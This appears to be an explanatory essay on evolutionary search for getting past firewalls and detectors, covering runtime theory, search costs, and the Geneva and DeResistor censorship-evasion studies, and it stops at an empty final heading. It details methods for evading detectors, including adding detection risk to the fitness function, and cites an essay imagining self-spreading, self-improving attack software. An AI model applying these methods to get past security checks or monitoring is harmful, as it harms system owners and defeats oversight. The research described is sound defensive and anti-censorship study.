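# Evolutionary search for software that gets past security systems, and the resources it would need

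## What would it mean to evolve an attack program?

In evolutionary search, a computer looks for a good program, design or input by making a batch of variants, testing each one, keeping the best, making new variants from those, and repeating. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good answer but don't know how to write one down. Since at least 1990, researchers have asked whether it could produce software that gets past computer defences. The answer depends on what the search has to achieve and on the resources each trial needs.

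### A harmless example

Suppose someone has forgotten the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit but knows that 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100 degrees Celsius equal 32, 50, 68, 86 and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. A computer can search for the formula by evolution. It starts with a *population* of *candidates*, which here are small random formulas that each take a Celsius temperature C and return a number. The *fitness function* scores each candidate, here by adding up its errors over the five known temperatures, so a lower score is better. One test of one candidate is an *evaluation*.

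The computer throws out the worst scorers (*selection*) and builds new formulas from the rest (*variation*), either by joining parts of two parents or by changing something at random in one. Each round is a *generation*. A lucky run might go like this:

| Generation | Candidate | Where it came from | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C × C | random | 11,016 |
| 1 | C + 30 | random | 138 |
| 1 | C × 2 | random | 128 |
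| 2 | C × 2 + 30 | parts of two parents | 26 |
| 3 | C × 1.8 + 30 | one number changed | 10 |
| 4 | C × 1.8 + 32 | one number changed | 0 |

A real run would have hundreds of candidates in each generation, most of them useless. When the candidates are programs, as here, computer scientists call the method genetic programming. It belongs to a wider family, evolutionary algorithms, whose candidates can be anything a computer can vary and score.

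The example works for two reasons. First, the computer swaps whole pieces of a formula, so every child is still a formula. If it changed keystrokes at random, most children would be gibberish. Second, the score gives *graded feedback*, which means it reflects partial success. The candidate C × 2 + 30 is wrong on four of the five readings, but its score shows that it is close. With *pass/fail feedback*, where the only results are "right" and "wrong", it would have got the same result as C × C.

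A fitness function can be a person's judgment instead of a calculation. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, describe the biologist Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching line drawings that a computer grows from a few simple "genes". A person picks the drawings they like, the computer breeds mutated copies of those, and within a few rounds the drawings resemble living things. Because a person has to look at the screen in every round, this method is practical for a few rounds but not for a million.

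### What the defences do

A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to rules. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes rules based on a message's source, destination and protocol. It advises organisations to block whatever the rules don't expressly permit. This keeps out a lot of traffic, but a company with a public website has to let strangers' requests in. A web application firewall inspects those requests for signs of attack.

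In 2009, Scarfone and Hoffman already thought that ordinary firewalls had become somewhat less effective in general, because threats had moved from the lower layers of network traffic to the applications. They also pointed out that an attack from one internal machine to another often never crosses the firewall.

A detector is software that classifies traffic, files or behaviour as harmful or harmless. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes the main kinds then used against viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Scanners compare files with a list of known patterns. Activity monitors watch programs as they run. Integrity checkers record a fingerprint of each file and raise an alarm when the file changes. All three could miss viruses, and scanners and integrity checkers also raised false alarms.

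Some of that is unavoidable. Spafford cites proofs by Fred Cohen, Leonard Adleman and others that no program can detect every virus without any error. He adds that it's trivial to write a program that catches every virus by flagging every file, but nobody could use it. So an attacker has good reason to expect that something will get past any general-purpose detector. The proofs don't establish how long it would take to find, or whether it would still do any damage.

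### Three different goals

Talk of software that "beats a firewall" tends to run together three goals, which call for different searches.

One possible goal is to pass a filter, which means that the candidate reaches the other side or the detector labels it harmless. Ordinary web page requests also pass filters, so a search that rewards only passing will probably end up with candidates that are no longer attacks. The fitness function must also check that the candidate still works as an attack.

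Evolutionary search can also look for a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. The flaw is a zero-day if the people who could fix it don't yet know about it. This search can run on the searcher's own computer without any filter involved. The usual form is fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for failures.

The last is gaining control of the machine behind the filter. That takes an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not allow. The exploit has to arrive intact and work on that particular machine.

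Evolutionary search can produce an attack that evades a detector without finding a new vulnerability. *Evolving Buffer Overflow Attacks with Detector Feedback* (Kayacik, Heywood and Zincir-Heywood, 2007) started with a working exploit for Traceroute, a common network tool, and included the output of an anomaly detector called Stide in the fitness function. The detector's anomaly rate fell from about 67 percent for the original exploit to under 3 percent, but the researchers had supplied the vulnerability at the start. Their purpose was defensive, to expose blind spots. *Evolving Successful Stack Overflow Attacks for Vulnerability Testing* (Kayacyk, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2005) also had a defensive purpose, evolving attacks to test important system services.

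The goals can also overlap, because firewalls are software and can have vulnerabilities of their own. Scarfone and Hoffman remind administrators to patch firewalls as vendors fix these vulnerabilities. Such a flaw could be much more useful to an attacker than getting one request past the firewall.

### The idea and its history

In the most alarming version of the idea, the attack program also copies itself. A short 2018 essay for people worried about AI safety drew on neural program synthesis, the attempt to make neural networks write programs, and on the recent news that a computer had taught itself chess and go from scratch. If a similar process could write a program that installs itself on other machines, the essay argued, each captured machine could help improve and spread the next version. The process would not need general intelligence, and because the gains would go into improving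 how it writes attacks, it might find new flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

The essay acknowledged its weak points. Neural networks could then write only simple programs, such as ones that divided two numbers or reversed a string. In a February 2018 survey, *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, Kant judged the problem "still far from being solved or even competitive with most existing methods". Readers objected that discovering a new processor bug and writing software to exploit it is far harder than writing a toy program. According to the essay, the decisive question was whether the process would get any reward for partial success.

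Its claim that existing viruses could not mutate was wrong, at least as worded, because Spafford was already describing "polymorphic" viruses that rewrite or re-encrypt their own code with each infection. These changes alter the virus's appearance but not what it does, so a detector that monitors behaviour catches every version equally well.

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), first presented at the Virus Bulletin conference in 2008, is the fullest early statement of the idea. It centers on the difference between changing how a program looks and changing what it does. Attackers had produced over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone, and as far as the three researchers could tell, people had engineered all of them. The paper argues that evolution needs only replication, variation and differences in reproductive success. Computer viruses already replicated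 and security software would do the selecting, so only useful variation was missing. Apart from a hint and some failed attempts, the paper reports, self-evolving malware (harmful software) had yet to appear.

Farmer and Belin made a similar prediction in 1990, not long after a self-spreading program had halted computing at many American universities and national laboratories. They thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus "with a robust capacity to evolve". They also identified the main obstacle, which is that small changes easily break ordinary programs.

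Spafford granted that a programmer could conceivably make a virus that evolves, but thought it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. Viruses at the time were typically between 200 and 4,000 bytes. His objection is a good one against a virus that carries all its evolutionary machinery with it. It doesn't apply to a search that runs on the attacker's own computers and sends out only the finished program, as in most of the published experiments.

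### Four conditions

With self-copying set aside, the idea rests on four conditions:

1. Attacks have an encoding in which small changes often still work.
2. Testing a candidate is cheap.
3. The test can recognise partial success.
4. What works in the test also works on the target.

Researchers argued longest about how to encode the programs. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that between several percent and several tens of percent of mutations leave a working program in the small languages designed for artificial-life experiments, compared with a fraction of one percent in the machine code of ordinary PCs. Ideally, they say, between 10 and 40 percent of mutations would be neutral, neither harmful nor helpful, because a lineage can accumulate neutral changes until a useful one occurs.

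If 20 percent of changes leave a candidate working, the search needs about 5 tests for each working variant; at half a percent it needs about 200. A laboratory search can tolerate this forty-fold increase if tests take little time and computing. A virus that mutates with every copy would die out at the lower rate, because each copy would need some 200 offspring to leave one that runs. This explains why Iliopoulos and colleagues thought that evolution by random changes to machine code was close to impossible, and looked instead to variation in larger pieces of code that already work.

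Some evidence points the other way. Agapow (1996), in *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses*, studied how similar the sequences of working programs are and concluded that programs are "far less brittle than expected". He still thought it unlikely that a virus would evolve from nothing, but he considered the further evolution of existing viruses feasible. His evidence is indirect, however, because similarity between working programs suggests that neighbouring programs often work but doesn't give the odds that a random change produces a working program.

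How easy it is to test candidates depends mostly on access to the detector. Someone with a copy can run it all night in private, but anyone else has to send candidates to the live system, where each failure may leave a trace in a log and the owner can block the sender. It also depends on the goal. A filter gives a verdict in a moment, whereas an attempt to gain control of a machine may disrupt it, and somebody then has to restore it before the next test.

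The 2018 essay suggested that a program is probably on the right track if it exits without an error, connects to the intended address or keeps up a long and varied exchange. But a web browser also does all of these things, so a search that rewarded them might well produce an ordinary network client. Kayacik's group had a better measure of partial success in the anomaly rate, which could fall a little at a time. A plain firewall gives no such measure, since it only lets a message through or blocks it.

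The comparison with chess fails because a chess program practises on the game it will later play, while an attacker practises on a copy of the target. A copy of a firewall product lacks its owner's rules, which each organisation writes to suit its own needs and revises as they change. The 2007 result has a similar limitation. It shows that evolution can get an attack past Stide, but not how the same attack would fare against a different detector.

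### What a search costs

One identity covers every search of this kind:

**total cost = set-up + number of evaluations × (cost of producing a candidate + cost of testing it)**

Set-up costs cover the copy of the target, the encoding, the fitness function and the wages of whoever builds them. The remaining costs come from repeatedly generating and testing candidates. Some invented figures show how the balance between the two shifts. If a machine rents for five cents an hour, a test takes one second, and random variation produces candidates for almost nothing, a million evaluations take about 278 machine-hours and cost $14, far less than a day of an engineer's pay. If each test takes two minutes because the machine must return to a clean state, the cost rises to about $1,670. Having a language model write each candidate for one cent adds $10,000, which is worthwhile only if its candidates are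 good enough to reduce the number of evaluations.

Nobody knows that number in advance, and a failed search uses as many resources as a successful one. If one run in ten succeeds, the attacker should expect to go through the repetition ten times, but the set-up only once.

Spending more money can speed up an evolutionary search only so far, because generations have to follow one another. A thousand machines can test a thousand candidates at once, but the next generation must wait for the results. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a laboratory strain of bacteria that took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to live on a new food, and they suggest that computer viruses could go through as many within weeks. Three weeks would allow about 58 seconds for each generation. A search on the attacker's own hardware could keep up that pace if its tests are quick. It would be much harder for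 a virus that has to reach a new machine, survive the defences there and copy itself onward in under a minute, 31,500 times in a row.

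## When does selection beat guessing?

The number of evaluations a search needs depends more on how much information each failed test provides than on how clever the search is. A guessing game illustrates the size of the difference.

### A ten-character secret

A secret of 10 characters, each from an alphabet of 64 symbols, has 64^10 possible values, or about 1.15 × 10^18. If a test reveals only whether the whole guess is right, the guesser will have to try half of them on average, and may have to try them all.

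If the test confirms each character separately, the guesser tries up to 64 symbols in the first position, keeps the right one and moves on, so ten positions take at most 640 tries. If the test confirms only pairs, each of the five pairs has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possibilities, so the maximum is 20,480 tries.

| What the test confirms | Tries, at most | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| Each character | 640 | under a second |
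| Each pair | 20,480 | 20 seconds |
| Each half | 2.1 billion | 25 days |
| Only the whole | 1.15 × 10^18 | 37 million years |

The secret and the guesser's speed are the same in every row. With blocks of k characters, the maximum number of guesses is (10/k) × 64^k. Because k is in the exponent, slightly coarser feedback requires far more guesses.

The guesser still needs at most 640 tries if the test gives only the number of correct characters, without showing which ones are right. The guesser can change one position at a time and watch the count, which rises when the new symbol is right and falls when the old one was.

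### The same game with random changes

This guesser is tidy and keeps notes. Evolutionary search makes its changes at random, and there is a body of mathematics on what that costs. Most of it starts from a very simple algorithm, the (1+1) EA, whose population is one parent and one child. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, set it out as follows:

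1. Start with a random string of n bits (zeros and ones) and score it.
2. Copy the string, flipping each bit with a small probability, usually 1/n, so that one bit flips on average.
3. Score the copy. If it does at least as well as the parent, it replaces the parent.
4. Go back to step 2.

In the easiest problem, OneMax, the score is the number of correct bits. When i of the n bits are wrong, a child is better if it flips one of them and changes nothing else. This happens with probability at least i/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most e·n/i evaluations. Adding up the waits as i falls to 1 gives about e·n·ln n. For n = 100 that is 1,250, and the smaller terms in the full formula reduce it to about 1,070. There are 2^100 possible strings, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30, so selection needs fewer evaluations than guessing by a factor of about 10^27.

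The last wrong bit alone takes about 270 evaluations, a quarter of the total, because by then nearly every change breaks a correct bit. Getting from 50 correct bits to 90 takes at most about 425 on average. An attacker facing a detector that raises an alarm only above some threshold may need only these early gains, which take far fewer evaluations per bit. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr want theorists to publish the time to reach intermediate scores as well as a perfect one, and the intermediate times may well be more useful for security.

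The problem that theorists call Needle is at the other extreme, with one string scoring 1 and all others scoring 0. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) explains that testing strings gives the algorithm no information about where the needle is. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derive the exact average number of evaluations, which for the usual mutation rate is close to 2^n/(1 − 1/e). With n = 100, this is 2.0 × 10^30. Working through a list of all the strings would take about 6.3 × 10^29, so evolution needs about three times as many evaluations as orderly guessing. This is because it retests strings it has already tried, and about 37 percent of its children are exact copies of their parents.

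Real software is very different from both problems. Even OneMax was hard to analyze. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) reports that later researchers doubted that the first precise analysis, from 1999, was complete, and that the next proof that the leading constant is e took another decade. Nobody can use these formulas to calculate how much computation a search against a real firewall would need, but they show which features of a score make a search quick or hopeless.

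### Plateaus

A plateau is a region of neighbouring candidates that all have the same score. Selection can't favour any of them, so the search wanders at random. Needle is one big plateau, but smaller plateaus can also take a lot of compute to cross.

The table below uses 100 bits and the invented figures from the earlier cost example, one second per test and five cents per machine-hour. In the second row, a correct bit counts only if every bit before it is correct, just as you can't judge a program's later instructions if it crashes at its first mistake. The third and fourth rows use Doerr and Kelley's formula for blocks of bits, where a block counts only if it and every block before it are complete. The formula is exact only for very long strings, so those two figures are approximate.

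| What raises the score | Evaluations, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct bit | 1,070 | 1.5 cents |
| The next correct bit in order | 8,570 | 12 cents |
| The next correct block of 10 | 200,000 | $2.80 |
| The next correct block of 20 | 48 million | $660 |
| Only the whole string | 2.0 × 10^30 | $2.8 × 10^25 |

An attacker with a modest budget can run the search in every row except the last. Pass/fail feedback on part of the problem is not a major obstacle if that part is small. But doubling the block from 10 bits to 20 multiplies the resources needed by more than 200, and a few more doublings make the problem infeasible for anyone.

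### Misleading scores

A score can also steer the search away from the answer. In the Jump problem, the score rises with every correct bit until the string is k bits short of perfect, then drops, and recovers only when all the bits are right. With n = 100 and k = 3, the search easily reaches 97 correct bits. A child with 98 or 99 correct bits is closer to the answer but scores worse, so the algorithm discards it. The search can only advance by flipping the three wrong bits at once and leaving the rest unchanged, which takes about 2.7 million evaluations on average. With k = 5, it takes about 26 billion. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) restates the standard result that the time grows in proportion to n^k.

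Recombining candidates might help a search cross such a gap, but researchers are still working out by how much. In *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima*, Eremeev and Topchii (2026) tighten the upper bounds on escape time for one algorithm that uses recombination.

The extreme case is Trap, in which every wrong bit improves the score, except that the perfect string scores best of all. The (1+1) EA needs on the order of n^n evaluations. For 100 bits that is 10^200, far more than Needle requires.

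Yet Trap's scores contain almost all the information a search needs, but in reverse. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021) uses a rule that selects candidates whose scores have been rare in the search so far, rather than candidates with good scores. Algorithms with this rule behave exactly the same on Trap as on OneMax. So a score that misleads one selection rule may still be useful to another. This isn't possible on Needle, because every wrong answer gets the same score.

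### Parts that have to change together

A pair of bits might score 1 when they are 00, 2 when they are 11, and 0 when they differ. Starting from 00, changing either bit alone lowers the score, but changing both raises it. Software has many such dependencies. For example, if a file states its own length, a strict program rejects it when an edit lengthens the contents without updating the stated length, or changes the stated length without changing the contents.

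If the two bits are the only wrong ones in a string of 100, the search needs about 27,000 evaluations to flip both and nothing else, compared with about 270 for a single wrong bit. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) covers the general case of m blocks of k bits, where each block's score leads away from its best setting until all k bits change at once. The upper bound on evaluations is of order (m·k)^k · ln m, which is about 3 × 10^10 for 20 blocks of 5 bits, ignoring constant factors.

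Now suppose the searcher knows which bits belong together. Each block has only 32 settings, so trying them all, one block after another, takes at most 20 × 32 = 640 tests. A good encoding can therefore save more than extra hardware can. The problem and the score are the same as before, and only the unit of variation has changed. This change is the mathematical core of the argument by Iliopoulos and colleagues for rearranging working pieces of code instead of mutating single instructions.

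### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods, including random guessing, perform equally well on average across all possible problems. This seems to rule out any advantage of selection over guessing.

The exact statement, in the form that Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give it, needs a few definitions. X is a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of scores. F is the set of *all* functions from X to Y, so each f in F is one possible problem. An algorithm never tests the same candidate twice, and it learns about f only from the scores. S(f, m, a) is the list of the first m scores that algorithm a obtains on f, and c is any measure of performance calculated from such a list. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number k, any c, and any m from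 1 to the size of X:

**Σ δ(k, c(S(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(S(f, m, b)))**

Both sums run over every f in F, and δ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation means that algorithms a and b reach any given level of performance on the same number of possible problems.

With two bits, for example, there are four candidates, and if each scores 0 or 1 there are 2^4 = 16 possible problems. Once an algorithm has tested three candidates, exactly two of the 16 problems match those three scores. The fourth candidate scores 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the first three scores don't help predict the fourth, whatever they were.

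The theorem's weak point is that it averages over "all possible problems". *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that almost all functions from X to Y are patternless lists of scores. An average over F is therefore mostly an average over those. A sharper version of the theorem gives the exact condition for it to apply to a smaller set of equally likely problems. The set must be *closed under permutation*, meaning that if you take any problem in it and shuffle which candidate gets which score, the result is also in the set.

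Needle problems pass this test, because shuffling only moves the needle, so the theorem applies fully to them. If s of N candidates are successful and every arrangement is equally likely, any non-repeating method needs (N + 1)/(s + 1) tries on average to find one. For the ten-character secret with pass/fail feedback, that average is 5.8 × 10^17 tries.

OneMax fails the test because shuffling destroys the pattern by which similar strings get similar scores. Most sets of problems also fail it. In the two-bit case, the 16 problems form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint show that a modest restriction, such as a limit on how sharply the score can change between neighbouring candidates, is enough to violate the condition. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) concludes that the theorem "can be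 a poor guide" for optimisation on real machines.

The fact that real problems have structure doesn't show that evolution works on them. Wolpert (2020) makes this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely, but showing that they aren't doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. That depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems it meets. Everitt and his co-authors weight problems by simplicity, so that patterned ones count for more, and find that some methods then beat random search. Under weak assumptions, though, no computable method beats it by much, because a function with a single needle at an easily described address also counts as very simple.

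Evolutionary search exploits a particular kind of order, in which small changes to a candidate usually produce small, informative changes in its score. Computer systems are orderly, but that alone doesn't show that evolution can get past one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given defence has the kind of order the search exploits.

### Detectors

Many defences leak some information, as Stide did through its anomaly rate. A fuzzer can reward an input for reaching code that no earlier input reached. If one candidate's connection stays open for a few messages and another's closes at once, the first candidate probably got further. Geneva, a program that evolves ways around internet censorship, did better than random search.

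A search that rewards only a low alarm score is in something like Trap, since harmless candidates usually score best.

Whether a search gets graded feedback often depends on the searcher's access to the program. Suppose a piece of code runs only when an input equals one particular 32-bit number. Someone outside the program sees only success or failure, and needs about 2.1 billion tries on average to find the number among 4.3 billion possibilities. A tester with the source code can make the program show whether each input was too high or too low, which reduces the search to about 32 tries. *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques* (Arcuri, 2009) offers a first theoretical foundation for search-based software testing, including an analysis of several search methods on a small program that classifies triangles.

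A defender can reduce selection's advantage by returning "blocked" instead of a score. This helps only if successes are rare. If 99 in every million candidates get through, guessing takes an average of about 10,000 tries by the (N + 1)/(s + 1) formula, and an attacker who can make that many tries doesn't need evolution.

Changing the rules is another option. Wolpert and Macready extended their theorem to problems that change during the search. Averaged over all the ways a problem could change, the methods again perform equally well. In practice, old scores remain useful to the extent that the new rules resemble the old ones, so small routine updates may set a search back very little.

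### Keys

A well-implemented 128-bit key is about as close to Needle as an engineered system can be, because a key with one wrong bit fails exactly as a key with 64 wrong bits does. Finding the right key among 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities takes 1.7 × 10^38 tries on average, or about 5 × 10^18 years at a trillion tries a second. Neither a larger population nor a better mutation rule changes that average.

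This rests on two assumptions. One is that the cipher has no hidden structure that would let somebody do better than guessing. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in common use, though cryptographers have spent decades looking for such structure. The other is that the system is well-implemented. Suppose a program checks a secret character by character and stops at the first wrong one. It then takes slightly longer when more of the beginning is right, and anyone who can measure the delay moves from the last row of the first table to the first row. Careful programmers therefore make such comparisons take the same time whatever the input. A key that a person chose, or that a faulty random number generator produced, is also easier to guess, because some values are more likely than others and a guesser can try those first.

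### Proofs

Formal verification can rule out the input a search is looking for, whereas a cryptographic key exists but is too hard to find. When engineers formally verify a program, they prove mathematically that it has some property for every possible input, for example that it never writes outside the memory set aside for it. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, no input can make the program write outside that memory. Graded feedback doesn't help then, because even a search that keeps improving its score will never find such an input.

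A search could still succeed where the proof's assumptions fail. A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully and that the processor and memory behave according to their specifications. It covers only the properties somebody wrote down, so a program with perfect memory safety may still let the wrong person log in. It also covers only the verified component, which may share a machine with unproven drivers, and an administrator may have configured it badly.

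## Has evolutionary search got past real firewalls?

Evolutionary search has got past real firewalls, if that means the firewall let through something its owner wanted to block. The clearest case is *Geneva* (Bock, Hughey and colleagues, 2019), an anti-censorship project whose program evolved ways around the internet filters of China, India and Kazakhstan while those filters were running. Other researchers have evolved attacks that pass web application firewalls and intrusion detectors, mostly in laboratories. Hardly any of this work tested whether the evolved traffic could take control of a system behind the filter.

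### How a censor loses track

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, which the receiving computer puts back in order. Most of China's censorship system, the Great Firewall, inspects copies of these packets while the originals continue to their destination. When it detects a forbidden word, it sends both computers forged instructions to close the connection.

To do this, the censor has to keep a record of every connection, including which packet should come next. It has so many connections to follow that it implements the rules of network traffic only in part. When it loses track of a connection, it usually leaves that connection alone. A user can therefore read a forbidden page if their computer handles its packets in a way that makes the censor, but not the website, lose track of the connection.

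Researchers had been finding such tricks by hand for years, working out how a particular censor behaved before designing anything against it. Geneva automates the search. It runs entirely on the user's computer, and the website's operators don't have to change anything or even know about it.

A censor that lets unfamiliar traffic through is easier to get past than a firewall that follows Scarfone and Hoffman's advice and blocks everything its rules don't permit. The Great Firewall also has a list of addresses for which it drops every packet. According to the University of Maryland's project page, Geneva can't get around that kind of blocking.

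### What Geneva varies and rewards

A candidate in Geneva is a small program for handling packets. It uses *triggers* to pick out packets with certain features, then applies actions to them. Geneva allows four actions: drop a packet, duplicate it, split it, or alter a field in its header, the part that holds delivery information.

The fitness function starts with a real test, in which the computer requests something forbidden while the candidate handles the packets. A candidate scores well if the request goes through and gets a large penalty if the censor interferes. It gets a smaller penalty for triggers that never fire. Once it succeeds, it also gets small penalties for each extra packet it sends and each action it uses, so that the search ends with short, simple strategies.

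The search works even though changing one header field can end the whole connection, which Bock and colleagues acknowledge seems odd. They saw the searches go through stages that nobody had programmed. Candidates whose triggers fired displaced the rest, and then those that left the connection intact displaced those that broke it. Some of the survivors fooled the censor, and shorter versions of these took over. The score separates these stages, so the plateau before the first success is much smaller than with a bare pass/fail result.

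The Great Firewall also fails to block about 2.8 percent of forbidden requests even when the user does nothing to evade it. If these failures are independent, testing each of 10,000 useless candidates once would produce about 280 false successes. Geneva tests every candidate twice and keeps the lower score, which reduces the expected number to about 8.

### The sessions in China

The researchers ran 27 sessions against the Great Firewall over 16 days from rented machines in four Chinese cities. Each session started with 200 random candidates and ran for at most 50 generations. A generation took 5 to 10 minutes, and a session took 4 to 8 hours.

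Geneva found working strategies in 23 of the 27 sessions. The other four failed only because the researchers had barred it from altering large parts of the packet header, to push it towards less obvious solutions. Bock and colleagues sorted the successful strategies into four broad families by which of the censor's mistakes they exploited. The best strategies worked 98 percent of the time and others about half the time. Strategies from one family always appeared within the first three generations, or about 600 candidates. The slowest strategy that the paper describes took 23 generations to find, or about 4,600 candidates.

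According to the paper, Geneva found a working strategy in every experiment with at most 10,000 candidates. That figure fits the live sessions, which had populations of 200 and a limit of 50 generations, but the laboratory sessions had populations of 1,000 and the same limit, which allows 50,000 candidates. For comparison, the researchers generated strategies at random. Random generation produced no working strategy until they supplied triggers they knew to be useful, and even then it produced only one among 100,000 candidates. One success is too few to estimate a rate, so the size of Geneva's advantage is uncertain, but it was probably more than tenfold.

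Computing power was a minor expense. At the invented rate of five cents per machine-hour from the earlier examples, a session would cost 20 to 40 cents. It would send and receive about 125 megabytes. However, China had made it difficult for non-residents to rent machines on the mainland, and the researchers report that getting the ones they used took considerable effort.

The Great Firewall also slows down repeated testing. After it catches a forbidden request, it blocks new connections between that user and that website for about 90 seconds. If Geneva had tested against a single site, 10,000 failed candidates with two tests each would have taken about three weeks. The researchers avoided this delay by choosing targets at random from a pool of 7,917 popular websites. A company's firewall usually protects only a few addresses, so an attacker couldn't spread tests so widely.

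### What the search owed to its building blocks

Geneva's four actions are a compromise between two other designs. A search that changed packets bit by bit could in principle eventually find any strategy, but the researchers expected it to take far too long. Recombining finished strategies from earlier papers would have been fast, but it would probably have rediscovered only what people already knew.

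Even with this compromise, there are far too many candidates to try them all. Bock and colleagues estimate conservatively that there are 2^89 meaningfully different strategies with nine actions, or about 6 × 10^26. The strategies that worked were usually much smaller, which helped the search.

The actions also keep some of the parts that have to change together consistent. A packet header contains a checksum, a number calculated from the packet's contents that lets the receiver detect damage. If a random change altered the contents but not the checksum, the website would discard the packet. Geneva therefore recalculates the checksum after each alteration, unless the alteration is to the checksum itself. It can also take new field values from real packets it has recorded, because most random values would make no sense. People who understood networks made these design choices before the search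 began.

Geneva's laboratory results depended closely on the four actions it used as building blocks. The team built 11 imitation censors based on what earlier researchers had reported about real ones, and Geneva beat all of them. In the process it rediscovered 30 of the 36 strategies published in three earlier papers. The other six needed something those actions couldn't express, such as a long pause between packets.

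Within those limits, Geneva found things that people had missed. Five of the eight subfamilies it discovered in China were new, and some of its strategies worked even though earlier research implied that they shouldn't. The researchers say they don't fully understand why one of the families works. The laboratory runs also exposed 11 bugs in the software used to run the experiments, although Geneva wasn't set up to look for bugs.

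### Different censors, different weaknesses

Geneva also succeeded in India, against the internet provider Airtel, and in Kazakhstan, where the government was intercepting encrypted connections to social media sites. In Kazakhstan it found three families of strategies in less than four hours. Bock and colleagues judged both systems easier to beat than China's.

Few strategies worked everywhere. One that succeeded 98 percent of the time in China always worked in Kazakhstan and never in India. Another always worked in India but never in Kazakhstan, and in China it was no better than doing nothing. Only one of the four families of strategies from China was highly successful in all three countries.

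A strategy developed against one firewall may therefore be useless against another. Geneva avoided this problem by training on the system it was meant to get past.

### Can the censor see the search?

Training on the live system exposes every failed candidate to the censor. Bock and colleagues realised that a censor could recognise Geneva's odd packets and block the user, or make bad strategies appear to work. *DeResistor* (Amich, Eshete and colleagues, 2023) tested how easily a censor could recognise these packets.

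They trained a machine-learning detector to tell Geneva's connections from ordinary ones, which it did with about 99 percent accuracy. Blocking a user after a single suspicious connection would still hit some innocent people, so they added a running tally for each internet address. The tally Λ (lambda) starts at 1 and changes with each verdict Y on a connection:

**new Λ = old Λ × Pr(Y if the user is ordinary) / Pr(Y if the user is running Geneva)**

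The censor blocks the address when Λ falls to about 1/99. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 98 percent of Geneva's connections and 2 percent of ordinary ones. Each flag then multiplies Λ by 2/98, or 1/49. One flag isn't enough to block the address, but two in a row bring Λ down to 1/2,401, far below the limit.

In the experiments, the detector caught Geneva after two connections. That is less than one percent of its first generation, so a censor with this detector could have ended the search before any selection took place. But Amich and colleagues built the detector themselves, and no government is known to use it. Geneva's sessions against the Great Firewall ran to completion in both 2019 and 2023, which suggests that China wasn't blocking searches this way.

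DeResistor is their attempt to make the search harder to see. It adds the risk of detection to the fitness function:

**fitness = a × (success against the censor) − b × (probability of detection)**

The weights a and b add up to 1, and the experiments set both to 0.5. The program also pauses after suspicious tests while the user browses normally, which pushes the tally back up. In China, the detector flagged 45 percent of its connections, compared with 96 percent for plain Geneva, and the tally never got low enough for a block. But the search needed at least eight generations to find good strategies, whereas Geneva started finding them by the fourth.

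Amich and colleagues then updated the censor's detector and DeResistor in turn. When they retrained the detector on DeResistor's traffic, it caught DeResistor. When they updated DeResistor to match and made it pause after every test, it escaped again, and it still escaped after one more update to the censor. Because the researchers controlled both sides, the result is weak evidence of how DeResistor would fare against a determined government. But the experiment shows that a defender who watches for the search itself can force it to slow down.

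### What has happened to the strategies since

Some of the 2019 strategies still worked years later. Amich and colleagues' sessions produced one identical to a Geneva strategy from 2019, which worked 98 percent of the time in China then and 92 percent of the time in the later tests. Another strategy that matched one from 2019 still worked every time in India. These results are from 2023, so they don't show whether either strategy works now.

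Bock and colleagues had predicted that some mistakes would be hard to correct, because the censor had made them to save memory and computing. The strategies kept working, which fits that prediction. China may also have left the mistakes uncorrected because too few people used Geneva.

Censors had adapted before 2019, however, and several families of previously published strategies no longer worked when Geneva's creators tried them. The team started two sessions from copies of these failed strategies to see whether evolution could make them work again. Working descendants appeared after four generations in one session and two in the other. This isn't clearly faster than starting from random candidates, which could also succeed within three generations, but it suggests that a censor's update needn't set a search back far.

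The Great Firewall may also have become less uniform. In 2019, strategies worked about equally well from every Chinese city the researchers tried. In the 2023 study, one strategy worked 80 percent of the time in Qingdao but only 24 percent of the time in Beijing. Amich and colleagues suggest that some filters may have been overloaded or regional internet providers may have added their own rules.

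Geneva has remained a research tool. The University of Maryland describes it as a prototype that doesn't hide or encrypt what its users do. Researchers have since extended it so that a website can run it for its visitors. A tool that uses Geneva also helped find more than 100,000 blocked domains in Turkmenistan.

### Web application firewalls

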